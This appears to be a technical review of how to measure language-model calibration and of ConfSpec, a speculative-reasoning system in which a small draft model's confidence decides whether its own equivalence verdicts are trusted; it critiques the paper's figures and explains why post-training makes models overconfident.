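The same effect appears in the example with 100 verdicts, where a perfectly calibrated model with those confidence figures would get an ECE of about 0.04 on average. An ECE of 0.04 would therefore not be evidence of miscalibration. The measured 0.092 is harder to attribute to chance, because the 60 verdicts at 0.97 should contain about two errors and they contained nine.

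Binned estimates of calibration error improve slowly as the sample grows. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size and that the remaining estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels.

Bin placement also matters, especially when most of a model's confidence figures are near 1, because equal-width bins then put nearly all its verdicts in the top bin. Bins with equal numbers of verdicts avoid this, and Roelofs and colleagues found them more accurate. For Jev, Do Rosario and Atef used bins with equal numbers of verdicts and got an ECE of 0.099 with ten bins and 0.107 with fifteen.

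Several alternatives to plain ECE are in use:

- The debiased ECE estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce in each bin and subtracts it.
- The sweep method of Roelofs and colleagues keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.
- Smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average over neighbouring confidence values.
- The cumulative error, which *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses for model judges, adds up outcome minus confidence from the least to the most confident verdict and takes the range of the running total. In the example the total goes from 0 to −0.02 and then to −0.092 (after division by 100), so the range is 0.092.

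Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to part of the data and measure how much it improves the confidence scores on the rest. An imperfect correction can only miss some of the miscalibration, so on average the estimate doesn't exceed the true error. Unlike plain ECE, the method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

To compare the methods, Berta and colleagues simulated outcomes for 176 two-class classifiers, so they knew each one's true calibration error. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of runs, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. Still, plain ECE with equally filled bins was about as accurate as the standard V-ECE. The classifiers were mostly well calibrated and used tabular data, with at least 915 test cases each, so the result may not hold for an overconfident language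 model with a hundred labels. But equally filled bins are probably good enough for a yes-or-no checker with a thousand or more labelled pairs.

### Confidence in two possible answers

A model that picks the more probable of two answers always has a confidence of at least 0.5 in its choice, so half of the bins between 0 and 1 stay empty. A confidence of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance, whereas on a question with five options it would be three times chance. A model that gets fewer than half of its verdicts right must be overconfident. This can happen if the wrong draft steps are plausible enough to mislead it.

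With two possible answers, AUROC can also mean two things, and authors don't always make clear which they mean. It can measure how well the probability of Yes ranks true Yes cases above true No cases, or how well confidence in the verdict ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. Jev scored 0.868 on the first measure and 0.722 on the second. According to do Rosario and Atef, a router needs the second because it has to find the model's errors.

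The difference can be much larger. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of both the true Yes cases and the true No cases, and always give its verdict a probability of 0.99. It would score 0.80 on the first test, purely because it is often right, and 0.5 on the second.

Calibration also has to be computed separately for Yes and No verdicts. Suppose that 40 of the 60 verdicts at 0.97 in the first example were Yes, and that all nine errors were among them. A system that accepted those 40 steps would have an error rate of 22.5% among them, compared with the pooled rate of 15%. The pooled ECE can even be zero when Yes and No verdicts are each miscalibrated. For example, at a confidence of 0.9, a model might be right on 80% of its Yes verdicts and all of its No verdicts. If both are equally common, its pooled accuracy is exactly 90%.

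Jev's calibration gap was largest on the No side. The document supported 29% of the claims to which Jev gave a 5% chance of being supported, so its No verdicts at 0.95 confidence were right only 71% of the time. Because the probability of Yes was too low, do Rosario and Atef call this underconfidence, but it is overconfidence in the No verdict. In a system that checks draft steps, such errors would be false rejections, the less harmful kind of error.

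Pooling different tasks causes a similar problem. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports a low overall calibration error that hid differences between groups of questions. Miscalibration depended much more on the task than on the language, and *Zuse* recommends checking calibration on each task separately.

### The share of true Yes cases

If 90 out of 100 draft steps are equivalent to the target's, a model that always answers Yes with a confidence of 0.9 is 90% accurate and perfectly calibrated, even though it accepts all 10 bad steps.

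Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the average of the accuracy on true Yes cases and the accuracy on true No cases, so always answering Yes scores 50% whatever the mix of cases. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke safety rules. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has the higher ordinary accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

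Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for comparing how often different models misbehave, where both kinds of error distort the comparison. Balanced accuracy suits a cascade less well because it weights false rejections and false acceptances equally. Jev and OpenAI's far more expensive GPT-6 Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy across all claims (79.3% and 79.6%), but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%.

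"False acceptance rate" can mean either the share of bad claims that a judge accepts or the share of accepted claims that are bad. For Jev, the first was 23.2% and the second was 15.9%. The calibration of Yes verdicts concerns the second figure, which changes with the mix of good and bad claims even if the judge behaves the same way.

If a judge accepts 90% of equivalent steps and 20% of the others, 88% of its Yes verdicts are right when 63% of draft steps are equivalent, but only 71% are right when 35% are equivalent. Fu and colleagues found draft-step pass rates of 63% on grade-school mathematics and 35% on graduate-level science. A confidence of 0.88 that was accurate on the mathematics problems would be 17 points too high on the science problems.

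### What the reference labels measure

All these measures treat the reference label as correct. Human labels are imperfect, since raters disagree about some pairs, but labels from a larger model introduce a more systematic error. Scoring against them measures how often the small model agrees with the larger one, and the two may make the same mistakes.

Do Rosario and Atef's data include verdicts from both models and labels from people, so they show how much the choice of labels can matter. Jev's verdicts matched people's labels on 79.8% of the claims and Astra's verdicts on 84.8%. If Astra's verdicts had been used as the labels, a model with Jev's verdicts and an average confidence of 85% would have looked well calibrated, even though it was about five points overconfident when judged by people's labels.

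Individual verdicts change more than the totals do. Both models were wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Under Astra's labels, these 66 of Jev's 100 errors would count as right, and 41 verdicts on which Jev was right and Astra wrong would count as errors. Astra also accepted 24 of the 46 unsupported claims that Jev accepted, so more than half of Jev's false acceptances would not be counted as errors.

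Labelling errors that are independent of the small model make it look worse. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 85% of the time will appear to be right 81.5% of the time. For AUROC on data with equal numbers in each class, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives an expected shift equal to the share of wrong labels times |2A − 1|, where A is the true AUROC. With 5% wrong labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to be about 0.77.

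That rule covers only random errors. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that two labelling methods with the same number of each kind of error can distort AUROC by different amounts, depending on whether the errors fall on confident or unconfident verdicts. Measuring how often the labels are wrong is therefore not enough to correct the AUROC.

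Some researchers take the labels from a model of a different family. For *When Words Fall Short* (2026), a Llama model graded the answers of Qwen models and vice versa. This may reduce shared errors, but Jev and Astra come from different companies and still shared many. Asking the same grader several times doesn't solve the problem either. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that this misses some of the grader's errors and biases. The dependable check is to have people label a random sample, including cases where both models agree.

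Labels from a larger model are suitable when the system only has to reproduce what that target model would have accepted, because agreement with the target is then the right thing to measure. Agreement doesn't show that the accepted steps are correct, and ConfSpec's figures should be read with that distinction in mind.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

The belief that small models are badly calibrated rests largely on comparisons of their ECE with that of larger models, which are usually also more accurate. Higher accuracy can lower ECE even when confidence stays the same. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95, one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.35, while one that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15.

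In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a larger difference in accuracy went with a larger difference in ECE across 40 combinations of model pair and question set, with a correlation of −0.67. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used regression to adjust for accuracy and found that the language of a question still predicted the calibration error.

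Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- Compare the two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This kept a median of 78% of the questions.
- Reweight the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- Have both models judge the same pool of proposed answers instead of rating their own.

The three controls were applied to pairs of small and large models from three families, and to models with and without extended reasoning. Confidence was measured using stated confidence, token probability and agreement between samples. At least one control changed which model had the lower ECE in 86 of 120 cases (72%). The change clearly exceeded sampling error in 31 of the 120, so about a quarter is a safer figure.

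On trivia questions, for example, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was right 41.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.328 for its stated confidence. The 72-billion-parameter version was right 71.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.206. On the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.270 and 0.276. Reweighting counted each of the larger model's right answers 0.58 times and each wrong answer 2.07 times, which raised its ECE to 0.400 and made it worse calibrated than the smaller model.

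A serious objection to the reweighting is that it makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If the confidences in the first example are corrected to 0.85, 0.72 and 0.60, the model's ECE is zero. Reweighting it from 78% accuracy to 60% raises the ECE to 0.17, because the reweighting adds errors that the model did not make. A reversal therefore shows that the larger model's advantage depended on its accuracy, but not that the larger model was worse calibrated in the ordinary sense. The unadjusted ECE is the relevant figure for an engineer setting a threshold for one model, since misleading confidence does the same damage whatever its cause.

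The third control is the closest to a verification judgement, because both models judge text that is already given and face the same share of true Yes cases. Here the larger models kept their lead on the trivia questions when confidence came from the probability of the answer token:

| Model family | Smaller model | ECE | Larger model | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion parameters | 0.257 | 72 billion | 0.147 |
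| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.191 | 70 billion | 0.159 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0.274 | 120 billion | 0.169 |

Errors of 19 to 27 points are far too large for a confidence threshold to indicate accuracy reliably, so asking a small model to judge instead of write doesn't by itself make it well calibrated. However, like the olympiad checkers, these models had no reference to compare the answers with.

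## The main test case: a draft model checking whether two reasoning steps mean the same

ConfSpec, Liu and He's system, gives its judge the target model's own version of the step as a reference. They base their claim that small models are well calibrated on how the draft model judges whether the two steps mean the same.

### How ConfSpec works

A step in ConfSpec is a stretch of text that ends with a blank line. The system builds a solution in rounds:

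1. The draft model writes five steps in a row.
2. The target model writes its own version of each of the five, all at the same time.
3. The draft model reads the problem, the solution so far and one pair of steps, and answers Yes or No to whether the two mean the same. The probability of that answer token is the confidence.
4. If the confidence is at least 0.9, the answer stands. If it is lower, the system puts the same question to the target model, whose answer is final.
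5. The system goes through the pairs in order and stops at the first No. The draft steps before that point join the solution, and the system discards the rest.

In the coat example, the draft model compares its own step, which ends in 108, with the target model's step. It answers Yes with confidence 0.91, so the step is accepted without a check by another model. The draft model's next step adds a delivery charge that the target's version leaves out, and it answers Yes with confidence 0.74. That is too low to accept the step, so the target model judges the pair, answers No, and the round ends. If the draft model had written 105 in the first step and answered Yes with confidence 0.93, the wrong price would have been accepted unchecked.

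The paper leaves three details unclear for anyone rebuilding the system. Liu and He write that the target model takes over after the first rejection, but in their pseudocode it does so only if the first draft step of a round fails. Otherwise the draft model drafts again. The pseudocode also has the target continue from the end of the step it is meant to match, which would compare each draft step with the target's version of the next one. The system presumably does what Fu and colleagues describe, where the target starts from the end of the previous draft step. It is also unclear whether the confidence is the raw probability of the answer token or that probability divided by the combined probability of Yes and No.

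### What the gate saves

In ConfSpec, the target model writes its own version of every draft step, so it does no less writing than it would alone. The versions after the first No are discarded. At the pass rates Fu and colleagues found, and if pairs pass independently, a round of five adds about 1.5 draft steps to a solution in grade-school mathematics and about half a step in graduate-level science. ConfSpec saves time because the target writes the five versions in parallel, provided the hardware can run them all at once.

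The confidence gate also saves time because the target model doesn't have to judge the pairs that the draft model settles. Liu and He measured the effect with a draft model of 1.5 billion parameters and a target of 32 billion, both from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, on five sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. At their average speeds, a solution that takes the target model 100 seconds alone takes about 70 seconds if the system drafts steps and the target judges every pair, and about 60 seconds with the gate at 0.9. Drafting and parallel writing therefore account for about three quarters of the time saved, and the gate accounts for the rest.

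The paper's headline speedup of up to 2.24 times comes from combining ConfSpec with ordinary speculative decoding on one set of problems. Alone, ConfSpec was on average 1.68 times as fast as the DeepSeek target, and 1.30 times as fast as the target in a second pair, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. For the Qwen3 pair, a simple form of speculative decoding that guesses tokens by looking for repeated phrases reached 1.37 times without a step judge, and it guarantees that the output follows the target's probabilities. An engineer with those two models would have reason to use ConfSpec only in combination with the simpler method, since the two together reached 1.65 times.

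### Other ways to judge a draft step

*Vanguard* (2026), a paper on agents that work from screenshots, sorts the judges in such systems by the source of the verdict: a grade from the target model, a score from a separate reward model trained to rate steps, or a signal from the draft model itself, such as its token probabilities or its answer to a check question. ConfSpec asks the draft model a check question but, unlike most systems, also gives it the target's step as a reference.

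| System | Judge | What the verdict is about | Steps the target writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfSpec | Draft model, or the target if the draft model is unsure | Whether two steps mean the same | All |
| Lookahead Reasoning | A separate model with 7 billion parameters | Whether two steps mean the same | All |
| SpecReason | Target model | How useful one step is, from 0 to 9 | Only rejected ones |
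| SpecGuard | No model; a formula | The draft model's token probabilities and attention | Only rejected ones |

*SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reduces how much the target model has to write. The target reads each draft step, gives it a one-token score and writes a replacement only if the score is below a threshold such as 7. Pan and colleagues estimate that scoring a step takes about as long as writing one or two tokens, because a model can read many tokens in a single pass. Their small models wrote between 37% and 80% of the steps. The system was 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the target alone, and its accuracy was 0.4 to 9.0 points higher.

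In later tests by Liu and He, SpecReason with a score threshold of 7 got 38.3% on AIME24, a set of problems from a hard American school competition, while the target model alone got 68.5%. Raising the threshold to 9 brought accuracy back to 60.2% but made the system slower than the target alone. Fu and colleagues also found large accuracy losses, and on grade-school problems the target gave the top score to 93% of draft steps, so the score hardly separated good steps from bad.

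Much of the conflict probably comes from the length limit. Pan and colleagues stopped every solution at 8,192 tokens, which favours a terse draft model over a target that is cut off before it finishes. With one pair of models, SpecReason's lead on AIME fell from 16.2 points at a limit of 4,096 tokens to 4.7 points at 8,192. The later tests allowed 32,000 tokens, enough for the target to finish. The choice of target matters too. When Pan and colleagues switched to a weaker one, they had to raise the threshold to maintain accuracy, and the small model wrote 23.2% of the steps instead of 40.8%.

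Scoring a draft step on its own also differs from comparing it with the target's step. A fluent step that leads nowhere can look useful on its own, but a judge that compares it with the target's step can detect that the two differ. Lookahead Reasoning, the system of Fu and colleagues, uses this comparison, and its accuracy stayed between 1.0 point above and 2.1 points below the target's. A judge with 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion. On AIME24, the system scored 69.0% with the larger judge and 69.2% with the smaller. With a model of about 100 million parameters, which turns each step into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are, it scored 64.0% or 66.7%, depending on the threshold.

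So a general model with 7 billion parameters can apparently judge every pair of steps without a gate. In the tests by Liu and He, Lookahead Reasoning came within 0.3 points of ConfSpec's average accuracy on the DeepSeek pair of models. It was slower, running at 1.39 times the target model's speed while ConfSpec ran at 1.68 times, and its judge needs separate hardware. ConfSpec replaces that judge with a model that is already running, and it uses a gate because this model can't judge every pair of steps on its own.

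The speed difference may arise because the judge is lenient, since accepting more draft steps also makes a system faster. Pan and colleagues estimate that a large model can give a verdict in the time it takes to generate one or two tokens. If so, ten seconds out of 70 is a lot to save on verdicts, although ConfSpec's prompt may take longer to process than SpecReason's. The ablation by Liu and He reports accuracy and speed but not the acceptance rates needed to distinguish between these explanations.

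SpecGuard, described in *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026), does not use a judge. The draft model writes several candidates for each step, and a program picks the one most similar to the others. SpecGuard accepts this candidate if a weighted average of two scores is high enough. One score is the probability of the step's least likely token. The other measures how much of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, went to the problem and the steps already accepted. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SpecGuard scored 85.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the larger model alone scored 83.0%. However, the larger model reached 84.9% with a majority vote over several attempts, so sampling probably accounts for most of the gain. SpecGuard uses the draft model's confidence in writing a step, which is little evidence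 of whether a small model's confidence can be trusted when it compares two steps.

*DualSpec* (2026), a paper on research agents, also uses a Yes-or-No question but puts it to the larger model. It asks whether a draft step is likely to make progress and compares the log-odds of Yes with a threshold. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) argues that model judges in general are biased and unreliable, and instead compares draft and target reasoning using the target model's internal states.

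### The evidence on calibration

Liu and He tested their claim on MATH500. They had each draft model judge pairs of steps and counted a verdict as right if it matched the target model's.

| | DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Right, all verdicts | 56% | 71% |
| Right, verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more | 81% | 87% |
| Share of verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more | 61% | 85% |

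Nearly one in five of the DeepSeek model's high-confidence verdicts was wrong, although the ConfSpec paper calls such verdicts "overwhelmingly correct". The average confidence in this group must be above 0.9, so calibrated verdicts would be right at least 90% of the time. The DeepSeek model's accuracy is therefore at least nine points too low for its confidence, and the Qwen3 model's at least three. If the average confidence was 0.97, the gaps are 16 and 10 points. Both models were overconfident in the range where ConfSpec acts on their verdicts without checking them.

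The strength of this evidence depends on the number of verdicts, which Liu and He do not give. With 300 verdicts, chance could easily explain the three-point gap for Qwen3 but not the nine-point gap for DeepSeek. They report neither an ECE nor accuracy at successive confidence levels, so their evidence for good calibration rests on a single confidence threshold of 0.9. The abstract still made the same claim when Liu and He published the work, with Zane Cao as a third author, at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026.

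The table does show that confidence discriminates between right and wrong verdicts. Confident verdicts were right much more often than verdicts in general, by 25 percentage points for DeepSeek and 16 for Qwen3. This is more impressive given that DeepSeek's overall accuracy was 56%, which is close to guessing on a question with two answers. If the target accepted 60% of the pairs, a judge that always answered Yes would have scored higher than DeepSeek.

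### Figures that do not add up

Overall accuracy has to be the weighted average of accuracy above the threshold and accuracy below it. With three of the four quantities known, the fourth follows:

```
DeepSeek:  0.61 × 0.81 = 0.494
           (0.56 − 0.494) / 0.39 = 0.17

Qwen3:     0.85 × 0.87 = 0.740, which is more than 0.71
```

The Qwen3 figures can't all describe the same set of verdicts. Even if every verdict with confidence below 0.9 had been wrong, the model would have been right 74% of the time overall, but the paper reports 71%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since the lowest values that round to 85% and 87% still give 73%.

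The DeepSeek figures are possible but odd, because they imply that only 17% of the verdicts with confidence below 0.9 were right. Liu and He describe these cases as ambiguous, but a model that can't decide between Yes and No should be right about half the time. Reversing every one of these verdicts would make 83% of them right, and the system would hardly need the target model to judge them.

The figures may not add up because some come from different runs or different sets of pairs, or because the accuracy figures are averages over problems while the shares are counts of steps. Which explanation is right affects how useful the gate looks. If the accuracy figures are correct and the uncertain verdicts were right half the time, the share of verdicts with confidence above 0.9 would have to be 19% for DeepSeek and 57% for Qwen3, so the draft model would settle far fewer cases than the 61% and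 85% in the paper.

How well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones is just as uncertain. If DeepSeek's figures are correct, the split at 0.9 alone gives an AUROC of 0.81, which would be very good for a model of this size. If its uncertain verdicts were right half the time and the other two figures stayed the same, the AUROC would be 0.67.

### What happens when the threshold moves

The ablation on the DeepSeek pair is a better test of the gate. Liu and He changed only the judge and the threshold, and measured the accuracy of the final answers.

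| Who judges the pairs | Average accuracy, five tests | AIME24 | MATH500 | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model alone | 60.9% | 35.9% | 81.9% | 2.17× |
| Gate at 0.8 | 72.6% | 49.4% | 90.6% | 1.83× |
| Gate at 0.9 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 92.4% | 1.68× |
| Gate at 0.95 | 81.7% | 68.5% | 92.4% | 1.56× |
| Target model alone | 81.8% | 68.8% | 92.4% | 1.42× |

The target model scored 82.0% on average when it wrote the whole solution. A gate at 0.9 therefore lowers the score by half a point, and the scores in the rows from 0.9 downwards are too close to rank. On AIME24, Fu and colleagues report a spread of about five points for the same target model. If that is the spread between single runs, an average over sixteen runs is still uncertain by more than a point.

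Without the gate, the draft model is a very bad judge. It could see the target's step each time, yet the system scored only 35.9% on AIME24. Fu and colleagues tested the same two models on the same problems. The draft model scored 28.5% when it wrote everything itself, while a system that accepted 40% of draft steps at random scored 59.6%. The set-ups differ in detail, but the draft model's verdicts seem to have been worse than random acceptance. False rejections only slow the system down, so the low score must come from false acceptances, and the model probably answered Yes to nearly everything.

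That suggests an explanation for the strange 17%. The draft model may lean so far towards Yes that a pair must score about 0.9 before it is more likely than not to be equivalent. Most Yes verdicts below 0.9 would then be wrong, as DeepSeek's figures imply. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would add mostly false acceptances, and average accuracy did fall by nine points. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the Qwen3 figures. An easy check would be to count right and wrong verdicts between 0.8 and 0.9, separately for Yes and No. If the guess is correct, 0.9 works as a threshold for this model because it happens to offset the leaning towards Yes. It would have no special meaning as a probability, and another draft model could need a threshold of 0.7 or 0.98.

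The drop between 0.9 and 0.8 is also very uneven, at under two points on MATH500 and 19 on AIME24. Liu and He measured the draft models' confidence on MATH500, where a bad threshold does the least harm. Someone who tuned the gate on MATH500 alone might well have chosen 0.8 for the extra speed and lost a quarter of the correct answers on harder problems. The ablation that favours 0.9 uses the same five tests as the main results. That is a small worry because 0.95 does equally well, but the table shows no safety margin below 0.9.

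It is unclear why the bare draft model did poorly when the 7-billion-parameter judge needed no gate. The difference may be due to size or training. The DeepSeek draft model was trained to reason at length before answering, not to give an immediate Yes or No, while the larger judge is a general instruction-following model. No test so far separates the two explanations, and knowing which is right would help engineers choose a draft model.

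### How 81% agreement can leave the answers intact

If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false acceptance, a 100-step solution has only a 37% chance of containing none. Solutions of that length are plausible, since in one experiment by Pan and colleagues the target model wrote only the first 40 steps.

On MATH500, ConfSpec reached 92.35% accuracy, against 92.43% for the target model alone, even though DeepSeek's confident errors made up 11.6% of all its verdicts (0.61 × 0.19). If each step of a solution carried that risk and every such error were a harmful false acceptance, only 2.5% of 30-step solutions would avoid one, so nearly all of these errors must have been harmless.

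Some of them were surely false rejections. The 81% figure reflects both wrong Nos and wrong Yeses, weighted equally, and Liu and He do not report the two separately.

In other cases the draft model's verdict was wrong only by the standard of the target model, which also makes mistakes. Pan and colleagues illustrate degrees of equivalence with the equation 9/s + t/60 = 4, from a problem about a walk and a coffee stop. The same equation in different notation is plainly equivalent. Writing 9/s + t′ = 4, with t′ standing for t/60, is fine as long as later steps keep to that definition. Writing 9/s + t = 4 is wrong. If the target model rejects the substitution and the draft model accepts it, the draft model's verdict counts as an error, but the solution can still be correct. Two steps can also differ completely and both be correct, for instance if one works out the price of the coat and the other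 first checks how discounts combine.

Reasoning models can also repair real errors, since they often go back over their work with a "Wait" or a "Hmm". Pan and colleagues note that only the text after the reasoning determines the answer. How much this helps depends on the problem. When Fu and colleagues accepted half of all draft steps at random, accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 88.3% on grade-school mathematics, but it fell by eleven points on AIME24. Where an error occurs probably matters too, because early steps often set the plan. SpecReason's accuracy on AIME rose from 33.2% to 37.3% when the target model wrote the first 40 steps, which added only 8% to the running time.

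This tolerance makes final accuracy an insensitive measure of a judge. Suppose a gate lowers accuracy on AIME24 from 68.5% to 67.5%, and solutions have 100 steps. If an accepted error either ruins a solution or does nothing, only about one step in 7,000 contains an error that ruins the solution. The same gate could still misjudge one pair in ten by the target's standard. Matching the target's final accuracy therefore shows that a system works on those problems, but not that judgements made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time. It also gives no assurance for uses in which each step matters, such as a proof that someone will read line by line.

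Purohit and colleagues offer a formula for the compounding in SpecGuard. They bound the chance that every accepted step is correct by a product:

```
(1 − ε)^T × (1 − δ)^C
```

Here T is the number of steps, ε limits the chance that SpecGuard rejects a correct step, δ limits the chance that it accepts an incorrect one, and C is the number of times the target intervenes. The formula has a sensible form, but its proof confuses the chance that a correct step is accepted with the chance that an accepted step is correct. A checker that accepted everything would have an ε of zero and would never call the target, so both factors would equal 1 and the formula would put the chance of a flawless solution at 100%. A valid bound must start from the share of accepted steps that are incorrect, which nobody has published for ConfSpec.

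False acceptances also become more common when a system gives the draft model several tries at the same step. Fu and colleagues let the draft model propose up to eight alternatives at each position and accepted any that matched. Accuracy on AIME24 fell from 69.2% to 64.6% with the 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 69.0% to 67.3% with the 32-billion-parameter one. A stronger judge seems to matter more as the number of candidates grows, although the scores vary enough between runs that this is uncertain. ConfSpec with four alternatives didn't lose accuracy, perhaps because it keeps the candidate with the highest confidence instead of any that passes. But it ran at 0.71 times the speed of the target model alone, which makes that setup impractical.

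### The limits that Liu and He state

Liu and He are more cautious at the end of their paper than at the start. They write that the draft model's confidence may be less informative for other model families or kinds of task, and they leave a systematic study of calibration across models to future work. They also acknowledge that a Yes-or-No judgement only approximates equivalence and can fail on steps whose logic is subtle or implicit.

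The ConfSpec paper's last reservation is about unfamiliar material. If the draft model's confidence is low there, ConfSpec will keep turning to the target model and lose only its speed advantage. The paper reports a similar slowdown with EAGLE-3, a speculative decoding method whose drafting component had learned mainly from short conversations. On long mathematical reasoning, its guesses failed so often that it ran slightly slower than the target alone, but the answers did not suffer because the target checked every token. If a ConfSpec draft model's confidence stayed above 0.9 on unfamiliar steps, the system would remain fast, but the draft model's mistakes would go straight into the solution.

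## Why small models are overconfident in general, and what could make a narrow judgement different

Liu and He present the calibration of their draft models as an exception to the rule that small models are overconfident. The cause of that overconfidence determines whether comparing two steps should be different from answering questions.

### Stated confidence that hardly moves

Shen's eleven models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each answered 1,471 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options repeat common misconceptions. Each of the 25,168 answers was a letter followed by a whole number for confidence. Shen used 200 questions from each set to fit corrections and measured the models on the rest. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right option always came first, so a model that always chose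 A would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.8%.

The Qwen2.5 models show the pattern on the science questions:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83.4% | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 97.9% | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92.2% | 0.579 |
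| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94.1% | 0.655 |

Adding a model's accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin, and an upper limit on that average otherwise. By this estimate, confidence stayed between 83% and 98% while accuracy went from 34% to 92%. Shen found the same pattern in all three families, with larger models better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards a stated confidence that hardly changed. The step from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters is an exception, because accuracy rose by 8.5 points but stated confidence rose by about ten, so the ECE increased slightly.

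Stated confidence also changes little when the test is harder. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters answered 72.6% of the science questions and 41.2% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, yet accuracy plus ECE was 95% on both. A low ECE from such a model mainly shows that the questions were easy for it.

The confidence numbers the models gave were also little use for ranking answers. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and was only 0.51 for the accurate 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the science questions. Part of this weakness comes from asking the model for a number. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took confidence from token probabilities instead, using five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven tests. The same Gemma model had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.83. The tests were different and Shen ran compressed versions of the models on a laptop, so the method may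 not explain the whole gap.

Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models and found them just as overconfident, which Shen takes as evidence that the overconfidence comes from the models and not from one prompt. But both prompts asked for a written number, so the result may not apply to token probabilities. Xie and colleagues found that token probabilities were overconfident too, although they ranked answers better. The Gemma model's average ECE was 0.159.

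### What post-training does to token probabilities

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and at this stage it is called a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding answers that people or programs score highly (reinforcement learning).

The two kinds of training favour different probabilities. Suppose a model meets many yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and Yes is right for 70% of them. If p is the probability it gives to Yes, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, then:

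```
Predicting text:  average loss   = −0.7 × ln p − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)   lowest at p = 0.7
Earning reward:   average reward = 0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)         highest at p = 1
```

Training on prediction pushes the model towards the true frequency, while training on reward pushes it towards certainty, because every No it gives on these questions lowers its expected score. Xie and colleagues make this argument in general terms. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that the best strategy puts all the probability on a single response. Their claim is slightly too strong, since a model that divided its probability among several correct solutions would earn the same reward. But a yes-or-no verdict has only one correct answer, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

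Ma and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning and tested it on AIME24. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding confident guesses.

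The size of the effect is clearest in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using the probability of the answer letter as the confidence. These are the ECEs:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
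|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Average of all six, up to 70 billion | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The small base models were about as well calibrated as the large ones, so small size alone doesn't make a model overconfident, at least in its token probabilities. Post-training caused most of the miscalibration, and it affected the small models more. Their average ECE in chat format was 0.277, compared with 0.164 for the large ones. An engineer who needs only a Yes or No token could try the base version of the draft model as the judge, but would have to keep a second set of parameters in memory.

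Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, training one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in three ways on the same data:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.135 | 0.809 |
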